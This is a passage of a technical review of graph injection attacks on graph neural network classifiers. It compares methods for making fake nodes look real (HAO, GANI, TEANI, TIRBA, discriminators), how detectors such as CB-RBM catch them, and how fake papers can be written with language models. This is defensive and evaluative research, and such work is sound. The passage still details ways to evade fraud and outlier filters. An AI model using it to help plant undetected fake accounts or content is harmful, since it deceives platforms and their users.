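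GAFNC adds 20 fake nodes to Pubmed's 19,717 papers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the papers raises about 197 false alarms and at most 20 true ones, so at least nine flags in ten are wrong. If it caught only 12% of the fakes, the rate Jiang and colleagues reported for COPOD, two or three of its roughly 200 alarms would be true. Even a detector that caught all 20 fakes would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its flags to be right.

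CANA's experiments are much easier for the defender in this respect because they have 2,099 fake nodes among 10,494 real products. The same 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 105 false alarms, and if the detector caught every fake, 95% of its flags would be right. A filter that works well on this data could be useless when only 20 papers are fake.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on how the defender responds to it. Dropping 1% of the papers from a training graph would probably do little harm to a classifier, but few platforms could suspend 1% of their users.

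Tao and colleagues give no false-positive rates, but their results suggest that the detectors remove real nodes when there is no attack. On Reddit, the victim misclassified 8.15% of targets after G-NIA's attack and filtering with any of the five detectors. The rate was higher, about 9.2%, when a clean copy of the graph was filtered. With COPOD on the Amazon network, the rates were 21% for the attacked graph and 25% for the clean one. Each detector probably flags a fixed share of the nodes. In the attacked graph these would be the fake nodes, but in the clean graph the filter could remove only real ones. A defender who ran such a filter permanently would lose accuracy whenever there was no attack.

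It is better to fix the false-positive rate first. In *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), Bayram and Cordy set their threshold to flag 5% of a held-out set of presumably legitimate nodes, then report the share of injected nodes above it. A 5% rate still produces many false alarms. In their graph of about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, it would flag about 7,600 legitimate ones. Phishing wallets make up 0.7% of the graph, or about 1,070. If injected nodes were as common as phishing wallets and the detector caught all of them, seven in eight flags would still be wrong.

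### Detectors trained on the attack

Evading COPOD or an isolation forest is weak evidence that fake nodes would evade a prepared defender, who may have information that an outlier detector doesn't use. For example, Jiang and colleagues published GAFNC's code, so a defender could train a classifier on its fake nodes. This classifier would have an advantage over the discriminator inside the attack, because the generator can't adapt to the classifier once its own training has finished.

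In practice, though, the defender may have no examples of the current attack. Bayram and Cordy point out that fraudulent accounts typically operate for days or weeks before anyone flags them, if anyone does. Simulated examples help only if the real attack resembles them, so a classifier trained on GAFNC's nodes might miss those from JANUS.

A poisoning attack leaves its fake nodes in the training data, where a defender can study them. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) presents a backdoor defence that finds most of the triggers in the training graph, trains a detector on them and uses it to remove triggers from new graphs. The method relies on triggers being too similar to one another or to their surroundings, and realistic features alone may not remove that similarity.

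An evasion attack gives the defender no such examples beforehand, but a cautious attacker might supply some. Tao and colleagues suggest first injecting 1% of the fake nodes without CANA to find out whether the system has a filter, and adding CANA only if these nodes fail. A defender who noticed them could learn from this small set of fakes, although they would be cruder than the later ones.

A literature search up to October 2026 found no study that trained a detector on nodes from CANA, GAFNC or JANUS and tested it on new nodes from the same attack. It is therefore unknown how well these nodes would evade a defender who had prepared for the attack in this way.

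### Checking whether a node fits its neighbours

Bayram and Cordy's detector, CB-RBM, needs no examples of attacks. It checks whether a node's features fit the average features of its neighbours, which an attacker can't edit. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that learns to assign low energy to typical data. The score measures how much a node's energy falls when the model takes the neighbours into account:

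$$\mathrm{CB} = \sum_j \left[\mathrm{softplus}(a_j + \hat{c}_j) - \mathrm{softplus}(a_j)\right], \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(x) = \log(1+e^x).$$

Here $a_j$ is the input that hidden unit $j$ receives from the node's own features, and $\hat{c}_j$ is the input from its neighbours. A unit with $a_j = 1$ adds 1.74 to the score if matching neighbours contribute 2, but only 0.07 if mismatched neighbours contribute 0.1. The detector flags nodes with low scores. In one example from the Ethereum graph, the median legitimate wallet scored 1,046 and an injected one scored 28.

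Bayram and Cordy simulated several attacks on the Ethereum graph and on a graph of about 11,000 Reddit users. The table gives the percentage of injected nodes that CB-RBM detected at its 5% threshold.

| Features of the fake node | Its neighbourhood | Ethereum | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Random noise | 100 | 97.2 |
| Legitimate | Random noise | 100 | 98.2 |
| Fraudulent | Includes the ten best-connected real nodes | 96.8 | 88.2 |

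The second row matters most for generated nodes, since a GAN aims for perfectly realistic features. Without neighbour information, the detector caught only 11.0% of these nodes on Ethereum and 4.3% on Reddit, the latter no better than random flagging. Labels for other kinds of abuse were not a reliable substitute. GraphSAGE caught 77.8% of the fakes on Ethereum when trained with 932 known phishing wallets, but none on Reddit when trained with 166 known banned users.

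However, the "neighbourhood" in the first two rows is random noise that replaces the neighbours' average features. Linking the fake node to randomly chosen real accounts instead might make it harder to catch, because the average would come from real data. The last row uses real neighbours, and detection is lower there. When Bayram and Cordy gradually replaced a revealing neighbourhood with a well-camouflaged one, detection fell below 50% once the camouflaged share passed about 56% on Ethereum and 58% on Reddit.

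Detection also weakens when the training data already contains fake nodes. When up to 10% of the supposedly legitimate nodes were fraudulent, detection of the attack in the last row fell to 39% on Ethereum. An attacker with access to the detector's gradients can also lower its detection rate.

None of these injected nodes came from a GAN, but CB-RBM would be a good test for GAN-generated nodes. A fake node that pulls its target towards the wrong class usually differs from that target, and even CANA's fake products fitted their neighbours less well than real products do.

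### From feature vectors to text

In the attacks so far, the attacker directly sets the numbers that make up a fake node's features. A real attacker has to submit a paper or a product description, and the platform computes the features from it. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether injection attacks still work under this condition.

Even if each feature of a generated node is within its normal range, there may be no text with that combination of features. GTR, one of the encoders Lei and colleagues used, always produces vectors of length 1. In two dimensions, a check that each feature is between −1 and 1 would accept every point in a square, but only points on a circle inside it are possible, and real texts may occupy only parts of that circle.

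The first design optimised the fake vectors, projected them to length 1 and used a separate model to turn them back into text. The GTR vectors of the resulting texts barely resembled the optimised vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on Pubmed. Adding the HAO term raised these to 0.67 and 0.59, but the text remained incoherent. In the second design, GPT-3.5 wrote the text from a prompt, such as one asking for a paper that could belong to several classes.

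The table gives a GCN's accuracy under evasion attacks. The second row is the best of several attacks that inject vectors directly. The two text rows use the MetaGIA injection method, the first with HAO and the second with the most harmful of three prompts.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.2 | 75.9 | 87.9 |
| Vectors only | 31.1 | 21.5 | 38.3 |
| Vectors turned into text | 65.8 | 65.1 | 58.6 |
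| Text written from a prompt | 80.8 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

Converting the vectors to text reduces the attack's effect by more than 60% on Cora and about 80% on Citeseer. Readable text generated from prompts does little damage on either dataset.

In their third design, Lei and colleagues used a gradient-based attack to select words and a language model to write a text containing them. With an open model, they could also block words that the text had to avoid. On Cora, this lowered accuracy from 86.5% to about 48%. On Cora and Citeseer, asking for more than around 50 words from a vocabulary of 500 brought no further benefit, because the model left out a growing share of them.

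They also show why a similarity check is easy to pass with word lists. If the target has $k$ words and the fake node has $m$, their cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by $\sqrt{km}$. To keep it above a threshold $c$, the fake node needs more than $c\sqrt{km}$ shared words, and it can use the rest of its budget on words from other classes. That leaves room for at most

$$\lfloor m - c\sqrt{km} \rfloor$$

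misleading words. With $k = 16$ and $c = 0.22$, a fake paper with 16 words can have 12 misleading ones, and one with 25 words can have 20. The longer list does more damage but is harder to turn into a natural abstract. A co-occurrence rule like Nettack's was no help, since Lei and colleagues found that so many pairs of words had appeared together that it had little effect.

The defender also chooses how to encode the text. When the defender used GTR instead of word lists, the third design lowered accuracy on Cora only from 87.2% to about 78%. The first design transferred even less well in the other direction, and accuracy was still about 85% when the defender used word lists. Attacks that inject vectors directly avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker and the defender use the same encoder.

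A defender can also use a language model to classify each paper from its text alone, which makes injected neighbours irrelevant. On Pubmed, without labelled examples, the model was 89.8% accurate both with and without the neighbours' text. On Cora, ignoring the neighbours lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 67.9%, whereas the attack lowered it only to 74.8%, so the defender would do better to keep them.

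These results suggest that it would be easier to write readable papers from GAFNC's word lists for Cora and Citeseer than from CANA's vectors. In CANA's citation network, each paper's features are the average of its word embeddings, so an attacker would have to find a coherent text whose embeddings have a particular average. The experiments with GAFNC and CANA did not turn the generated features into text.

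Later attacks generate the text first. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), a language model writes several candidate texts, a similarity measure selects among them, and a tool for explaining GNN predictions identifies the nodes to link to. There is more reason to generate text first when the victim uses a language model as its encoder because, according to *GRAPHTEXTACK*, an attacker can't compute gradients through the encoder or approximate it well with a surrogate.

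The validity of fake nodes also matters in domains other than text. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests attacks carried out as actions on a computer network, where a fake node is a new machine sending harmless traffic. Adding machines was the least effective of the paper's three attacks, and it affected a detector called E-GraphSAGE only when the attacker added more than 100. However, the attacker didn't optimise the traffic to mislead the model, so a generator might do better within the same limits.

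### When the correct answer changes

An attack normally counts as successful if the victim model's prediction changes while the correct label stays the same. A person can check that an image's correct label hasn't changed by looking at it. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the correct label also stays the same when a graph is attacked.

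They used synthetic graphs with two classes, for which they could calculate the most likely label of every node. A classifier that always gives this label serves as the reference. A changed graph then counts as adversarial for a model only if three conditions hold:

1. The model agrees with the reference classifier on the clean graph.
2. The reference classifier gives the same label after the change.
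3. The model gives a different one.

In these graphs, the probability of a link is 0.63% between nodes of the same class and 0.15% between nodes of different classes, so each link to a class multiplies the odds that a node belongs to that class by 4.2. Leaving its features aside, a node with three links to its own class and one to the other has odds of $4.2^{3-1} \approx 18$ to 1 in favour of its own class. Adding three more links to the other class lowers the odds to $4.2^{3-4} \approx 0.24$ to 1, making the other class more likely.

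The next table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely label changes when they gain links to the other class. Predicting labels from features alone is 68% accurate in the first column of results and 93% accurate in the second.

| Links added | Weak features | Strong features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 99.4 | 51.7 |

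The last row shows the budget that Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack. An attack that used all of it to add such links would often change the node's correct label, so a model that kept its original prediction would then be wrong. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. With a budget equal to the node's degree and very weak features, over-robustness accounted for 30% of a GCN's measured robustness.

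These percentages come from changing links between existing nodes in synthetic graphs, so they don't carry over directly to fake nodes on Cora. A fake citation also changes the evidence available to a classifier, though not what the paper is about. The more realistic the fake neighbours are, the more weight even an ideal classifier should give them. If a target has four real neighbours and seven perfectly convincing fake ones from another class, the wrong label may be the most reasonable answer. Greedy-GAN's main test allowed about that many fake neighbours. An attack with one fake neighbour per target, as in the main JANUS experiments, is better evidence that the model itself is at fault.

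### A standard for reporting results

A report on a generated-node attack should include at least the following:

1. **Clean baseline.** The victim's misclassification rate on the same targets without an attack, both before and after filtering. The second figure shows how much damage the filter does by itself.
2. **Budget per target.** The number of fake neighbours each target receives, next to its number of real ones. A total such as "0.1% of nodes" can hide a target surrounded by fakes.
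3. **False positives.** The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate such as 1%, with the number of real and fake nodes in the test, so that readers can work out how many flags would be right.
4. **An unseen detector.** At least one detector that played no part in training the attack or choosing its settings, and a classifier trained on earlier output from the same attack.
5. **Valid raw content.** For a sample of fake nodes, the actual text, account or network traffic. The researchers should compute the features again from this content, with an encoder that the attacker didn't choose, and measure the attack's success on the result.

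## Other ways to make fake nodes look real

A discriminator learns from examples what real nodes look like. An attacker can avoid training this second network by building an explicit rule for realism into the attack. Four attacks do this, but their experiments differ too much to rank them by success rate.

| Attack | Type and access | Fake nodes on Cora | Test for realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAO | Evasion, with a surrogate GCN | 60, with up to 20 links each | Defences that prune links between dissimilar nodes |
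| GANI | Poisoning, with a surrogate GCN without ReLU | About 124, with sampled degrees | An outlier detector, DOMINANT |
| TEANI | Evasion, with queries to the victim | One per target, with one link | Plots of node representations |
| TIRBA | Evasion, with queries to the victim | One per target, with one link | Plots of node representations |

### HAO's similarity penalty

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), from a different group than GraphAttacker, introduces the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO). It first compares injecting nodes with adding edges between existing nodes. Suppose an attacker wants to link the target to a node $v$ of another class but can only inject nodes. The attacker can link a fake node to both and give it features that affect the target's prediction as much as a direct link would.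 In a one-layer GCN without ReLU, if $v$ has three links, these are $v$'s features multiplied by $\sqrt{3/5} \approx 0.77$. The attacker can then keep adjusting the fake node's features, but not $v$'s, so injection can do at least as much damage as adding the edge.

That freedom also makes the attack easier to stop. As the attacker optimises the fake features, they become less similar to the target's, so a defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes can cut the fake node off. Chen and colleagues prove this only for idealised features that encode each node's class. But on Cora, the best pruning defence kept 83% to 84% accuracy under all five of their injection attacks, compared with 86% on the clean graph.

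HAO measures the homophily of a node $u$ by the cosine similarity between its features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \cos\left(x_u,\; \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\right),$$

where $d_u$ is the degree of $u$. With $k$ fake nodes, the attacker then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{u\in\text{fake}} h_u.$$

An example with two features shows the effect of $\lambda$. The first feature counts towards the target's class and the second towards a rival class. The target has features (1, 0). The fake node links only to the target, and its feature vector has length 1, so $h$ is its first feature. The damage is the fake node's second feature minus its first. The table gives the best fake node for each $\lambda$.

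| $\lambda$ | Fake features | Damage | Damage if the defence prunes links with similarity below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 |

The penalty reduces the damage to an undefended model but increases the damage to a defended one. A value just above 1.1 would get past this defence with damage of about 0.9, but the attacker doesn't know the threshold.

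HAO's penalty, like UGBA's similarity constraint, doesn't depend on the size of the features. This may be why it did little to bring TDGIA's fake nodes closer to real ones in CANA's experiments.

### HAO against pruning and other defences

Chen and colleagues added HAO to several attacks and tested them on models trained on clean data. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with HAO, first for the most accurate pruning defence and then averaged over all the models. Computers is a network of products bought together.

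| | Best pruning defence, PGD | Best pruning defence, TDGIA | All models, PGD | All models, TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1 → 52.6 | 83.4 → 57.0 | 61.1 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 65.2 |
| Citeseer | 74.7 → 69.1 | 74.8 → 60.9 | 54.1 → 48.1 | 52.5 → 46.6 |
| Computers | 84.9 → 79.3 | 88.3 → 74.8 | 61.8 → 59.2 | 66.8 → 65.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 68.2 → 55.4 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 54.2 → 45.1 | 49.7 → 49.5 |

HAO makes both attacks much more effective against pruning, but the average gains are smaller because HAO can weaken an attack on models that don't prune. For example, RobustGCN, a defence that stabilises the model's internal representations, kept 63.5% accuracy on Cora under one gradient-based attack without HAO and 69.8% with it. Defences also work better in combination, and the best combination for each attack with HAO kept 75% to 79% accuracy on Cora.

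This is a narrow test of realism because the defences prune links by similarity, which HAO increases, and the paper doesn't test an outlier detector. Chen and colleagues also apply HAO only to the features. They set its weight to zero when choosing edges because they found that it weakened the attacks. On Cora, each fake node can have 20 links, compared with about four for the average real node, and together the fake nodes increase the number of edges by nearly a quarter. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that HAO preserves homophily but may disturb the degree distribution and the range or type of the features.

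### Graphs where neighbours differ

Chen and colleagues define an attack as imperceptible if it keeps the distribution of $h$ close to the original, but their penalty pushes $h$ as high as possible. On Reddit and Computers, real nodes have an average $h$ of 0.31. A fake node with $h = 0.9$ would get past a pruning defence but still be unusual. Penalising $(h - 0.31)^2$ would be closer to their definition.

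Chen and colleagues also tested HAO on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs where it might be expected to fail because only about a quarter of neighbours share a label. On Chameleon, HAO reduced the best pruning defence's accuracy from 62% to between 37% and 53%, depending on the attack. On Squirrel, it lowered the best pruning defence's accuracy by at most about four points, and it weakened all five attacks against the best defence in a broader group.

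They found the success on Chameleon surprising and suggest that GNNs may learn a hidden form of homophily there. A simpler explanation is that HAO compares features, and linked nodes in these graphs have fairly similar features. The average $h$ is 0.62 on Chameleon and 0.58 on Squirrel, about the same as Cora's 0.59. HAO can therefore still work when neighbours have different labels, but it fits poorly when their features differ.

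### GANI's typical nodes

GANI, by Fang and colleagues, builds fake nodes one at a time. Each node gets a sampled degree and a random class. Its features are the words that occur most often in that class, and it has as many of them as the average real node has. If the features are continuous, each selected feature takes its average nonzero value in that class.

A genetic algorithm then chooses the neighbours:

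1. It excludes nodes of the assigned class, tests a link to each of the others on the surrogate, and keeps the better half.
2. It forms 40 random sets of neighbours from these candidates.
3. In each of 100 rounds, sets exchange some of their links and a few links change at random. Sets that cause more misclassifications are more likely to survive.

Many sets cause the same number of misclassifications, so ties go to the set that most reduces label homophily. If all of a real node's neighbours share its label, adding a fake neighbour from another class lowers the node's homophily from 1 to 0.5 when the node has one real neighbour, but only to 0.9 when it has nine. The tie-break therefore favours nodes with few neighbours, as TDGIA's formula does.

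HAO preserves homophily by making a fake node resemble its neighbours, whereas GANI makes the node resemble its assigned class and then links it to other classes. A detector that checks whether a node fits its neighbours, such as CB-RBM, might therefore catch GANI's nodes. However, simply pruning links between dissimilar nodes helped only a little against GANI. With 5% fake nodes on Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from about 84% to 77.3% without pruning and to 78.4% with it.

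The GCN's accuracy also fell from 72.9% to 70.3% on Citeseer, from 85.4% to 80.8% on Cora-ML and from 86.5% to 83.9% on Pubmed. These are modest losses for an attack that adds one fake node for every 20 real ones, but the victim retrains on the poisoned graph, which makes the attack harder. The GCN's accuracy on Cora was 81% to 83% under TDGIA, G-NIA and three other baseline attacks. Fang and colleagues had to adapt these attacks to their setting, which may have weakened them.

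### When fake nodes are too typical

All of GANI's fake nodes with the same assigned class have identical features. Injecting 5% on Pubmed adds about 986 fake nodes in three classes, or roughly 330 copies of each profile. A search for duplicates would find them easily. In a GAN, this would count as mode collapse. Fang and colleagues mention that an attacker could add some randomness.

Even a single copy may look odd. Suppose a fake paper contains the ten most common words in its class, each of which appears in 40% of the class's papers. A real paper in the class would contain four of them on average. If the words occurred independently, about one paper in 10,000 would contain all ten.

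The detector test results fit this concern. DOMINANT ranked none of the fake nodes among the most unusual 5%, and its AUC was 0.32 on Cora, 0.43 on Citeseer, 0.49 on Cora-ML and 0.20 on Pubmed. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the fake nodes follow normal patterns. But the AUC of 0.20 on Pubmed means that the detector rates a random fake node as more normal than a random real one 80% of the time. A defender could reverse the ranking to flag the nodes that are easiest to reconstruct, which would give an AUC of 0.80.

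Fang and colleagues also tested GANI with its neighbour search but random features, apparently copied from real nodes. On Cora, this lowered the GCN's accuracy to 79.5%, a drop about two thirds as large as the full attack's. On Citeseer and Cora-ML the drop was about 85% as large, and on Pubmed it was slightly larger than the full attack's. With GANI's features but random neighbours, accuracy hardly fell. An attacker who can choose edges well may therefore not need to generate features, and copied ones are realistic because they come from real nodes.

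### TEANI adds one word at a time

TEANI and TIRBA query the victim, as G²A2C does, but search for features differently. In TEANI, Zhao and Zhang link a blank fake node to the target and add one word at a time until the target's label changes or the word budget runs out. The budget is usually the average number of words in the dataset.

TEANI rewards each word by the rise it causes in the victim's loss, with a bonus if the label flips. If three words take the loss from 0.22 to 0.30, then to 0.28 and finally to 0.69, their rewards are 0.08, −0.02 and 0.41 before any bonus. For a node with one link, G²A2C would give a single reward of 0.47 for the whole node. TEANI's rewards show which words helped, but each word requires a query. TEANI is trained with proximal policy optimisation, which makes learning more stable by limiting how much each update can gain from changing the probability of a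 choice.

TEANI enforces realism with the word budget and a loss term that keeps the target similar to its neighbourhood. The loss term is close to HAO's measure, but it applies to the target instead of the fake node.

The budget caps the number of words in a fake paper but still allows too few. Zhao and Zhang illustrate the attack with one fake node that has five words and another that has one. They present these small numbers as a strength because the target's representation changes only slightly. But a paper with a single word would be unusual in these datasets, and a filter on word counts could catch it.

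Against a GCN, TEANI's misclassification rate was 59.7% on Cora, 64.2% on Citeseer and 47.6% on Cora-ML, 13 to 23 percentage points higher than G²A2C's. Against APPNP, its lead was only 0.5 to 3.1 points. The Cora figures for the clean GCN, TDGIA and G²A2C are identical to those Ju and colleagues had published, so Zhao and Zhang may have copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. If so, differences in setup could explain part of TEANI's lead.

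### TIRBA starts from a class centre

TIRBA uses the victim's second choice of class for the target. Lan and Yuan average the features of accessible nodes assigned to that class, and use this class centre $c$ to steer the generator. The fake features are

$$x = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{z + \alpha c + g}{\tau}\right),$$

where $z$ holds the generator's scores, $\alpha$ is the strength of the guidance, $g$ is Gumbel noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. Take a word with a score of −2, and let $\alpha = 5$, $\tau = 1$ and the noise be zero. If 40% of the papers in the class use the word, its value is 0.50. If only 1% do, its value is 0.12. The generator therefore starts with words that are common in the rival class and uses the victim's answers to improve on them. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing either of the other two components that Lan and Yuan tested.

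The method as described in the paper does not guarantee binary features. A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so every word in the vocabulary is slightly present unless the code rounds the result. Lan and Yuan define the budget as a limit on the number of nonzero features, but their penalty applies to the sum of the values. On Cora, a fake node with all 1,433 features set to 0.01 would satisfy a budget of 18 because the values add up to about 14. A check for fractional values would expose the node.

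The paper emphasises that TIRBA optimises features and edges together, but its main experiments test only the features, because each fake node gets one edge, which always goes to the target. With a GCN as the victim, TIRBA reached 63.8% on Cora, compared with 48.0% for PGD, the best baseline. It also led on Citeseer (74.0% against 58.6%) and Cora-ML (58.9% against 52.4%). On Pubmed it reached 88.8% and G²A2C 81.2%, but random fake nodes alone raised the rate there from 23.7% to 62.8%.

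Neither TEANI's paper nor TIRBA's tests a detector or includes an attack with a discriminator. Lan and Yuan cite TEANI but didn't run it.

### Diffusion and language models

A diffusion model is another possible source of realism. It trains on real data with added noise and learns to remove the noise step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a realistic sample. To use one for an attack, an attacker could add the gradient of the attack objective at each step. In a simple case, real nodes have one feature that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attack term adds a constant push of $w$. The generated values then follow

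$$p(x) \propto e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{wx},$$

which is a normal distribution with mean $w$ and variance 1. The attacker can choose $w$ when generating the nodes, whereas a GAN generally needs retraining when the weight on realism changes.

A diffusion model would also need only real nodes for training. Cora would provide more than 2,000 of them regardless of how many fake papers the attacker wanted, so the model would avoid the overfitting that stopped Wang and colleagues from using a discriminator with three fake nodes. However, generating each node takes many steps, and binary word features need a version of diffusion designed for discrete data.

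When nodes contain text, a language model can make the fake ones realistic. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, fake papers written from a prompt were readable but did little damage, and requiring them to include particular words made them more harmful. GANs have the same trade-off between realism and damage, but here the attacker produces text that a platform would accept as input.

### Rules compared with a discriminator

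The following table compares the approaches on practical grounds.

| | HAO | GANI | TEANI and TIRBA | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Graph, training labels | Graph, training labels | Graph, victim's probabilities | Graph, and gradients or rewards from a surrogate or victim |
| Main cost | One similarity calculation per step | About 6,000 surrogate tests per fake node on Cora | Many queries | Training a second network |
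| Stability | The penalty stays fixed | Random search, without gradients | Noisy rewards | Both networks keep changing |
| Binary features | Tests used continuous ones | Handled directly | Direct in TEANI, fractional in TIRBA's formula | Need a search or an approximate gradient |
| Graphs without homophily | Poor fit if neighbours' features differ | The tie-break loses its purpose | TEANI's similarity term may not fit | Can learn the usual pattern |
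| Control over realism | $\lambda$ | Budgets | Budgets and loss weights | Weight on the realism loss |

GANI's method is simple, but its search takes a lot of computation. With 40 sets and 100 rounds, the genetic algorithm needs about 4,000 surrogate tests per fake node, and testing the single links beforehand adds about 2,000 per node on Cora and 13,000 on Pubmed. The total is roughly 750,000 tests for 124 fake nodes on Cora and 17 million for 986 on Pubmed. HAO isn't completely stable, since Chen and colleagues had to limit the attack loss to stop it from overwhelming the similarity term.

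The best argument for a discriminator is that each of these rules leaves something out. HAO ignores degree and size, GANI produces duplicates, and TEANI allows papers with one word. An attacker could add a rule for each problem, but would have to think of each one first. A discriminator that examines ego networks can learn such patterns from data, including combinations of features and edges that are hard to describe. The most direct evidence is CANA's comparison with HAO, where the discriminator brought the same attacks' fake nodes much closer to real ones than HAO did. But Tao and colleagues, who designed CANA, ran that comparison themselves, and HAO is only one possible rule.

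The case for using a fixed rule instead of a discriminator is strongest when there are few fake nodes, because a discriminator can memorise them, while a fixed rule works equally well for any number. Training two networks against each other is also less predictable, because the same fake node's realism score can change from good to bad between rounds. Like a fixed rule, a discriminator can miss signs that a node is fake if it examines only part of the data, as Greedy-GAN's does.

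HAO is also a weak baseline for judging a discriminator on distance measures, because it was not designed to keep features close to real ones. A stronger baseline would penalise distance to the nearest real node, an autoencoder's reconstruction error and unusual degrees. A fair test would keep the same generator and edge budget, replace only the discriminator with these penalties, and compare detection rates at the same misclassification rate. It should also include a baseline that copies real features and optimises the edges, since GANI's results suggest that this simple method could be hard to beat.
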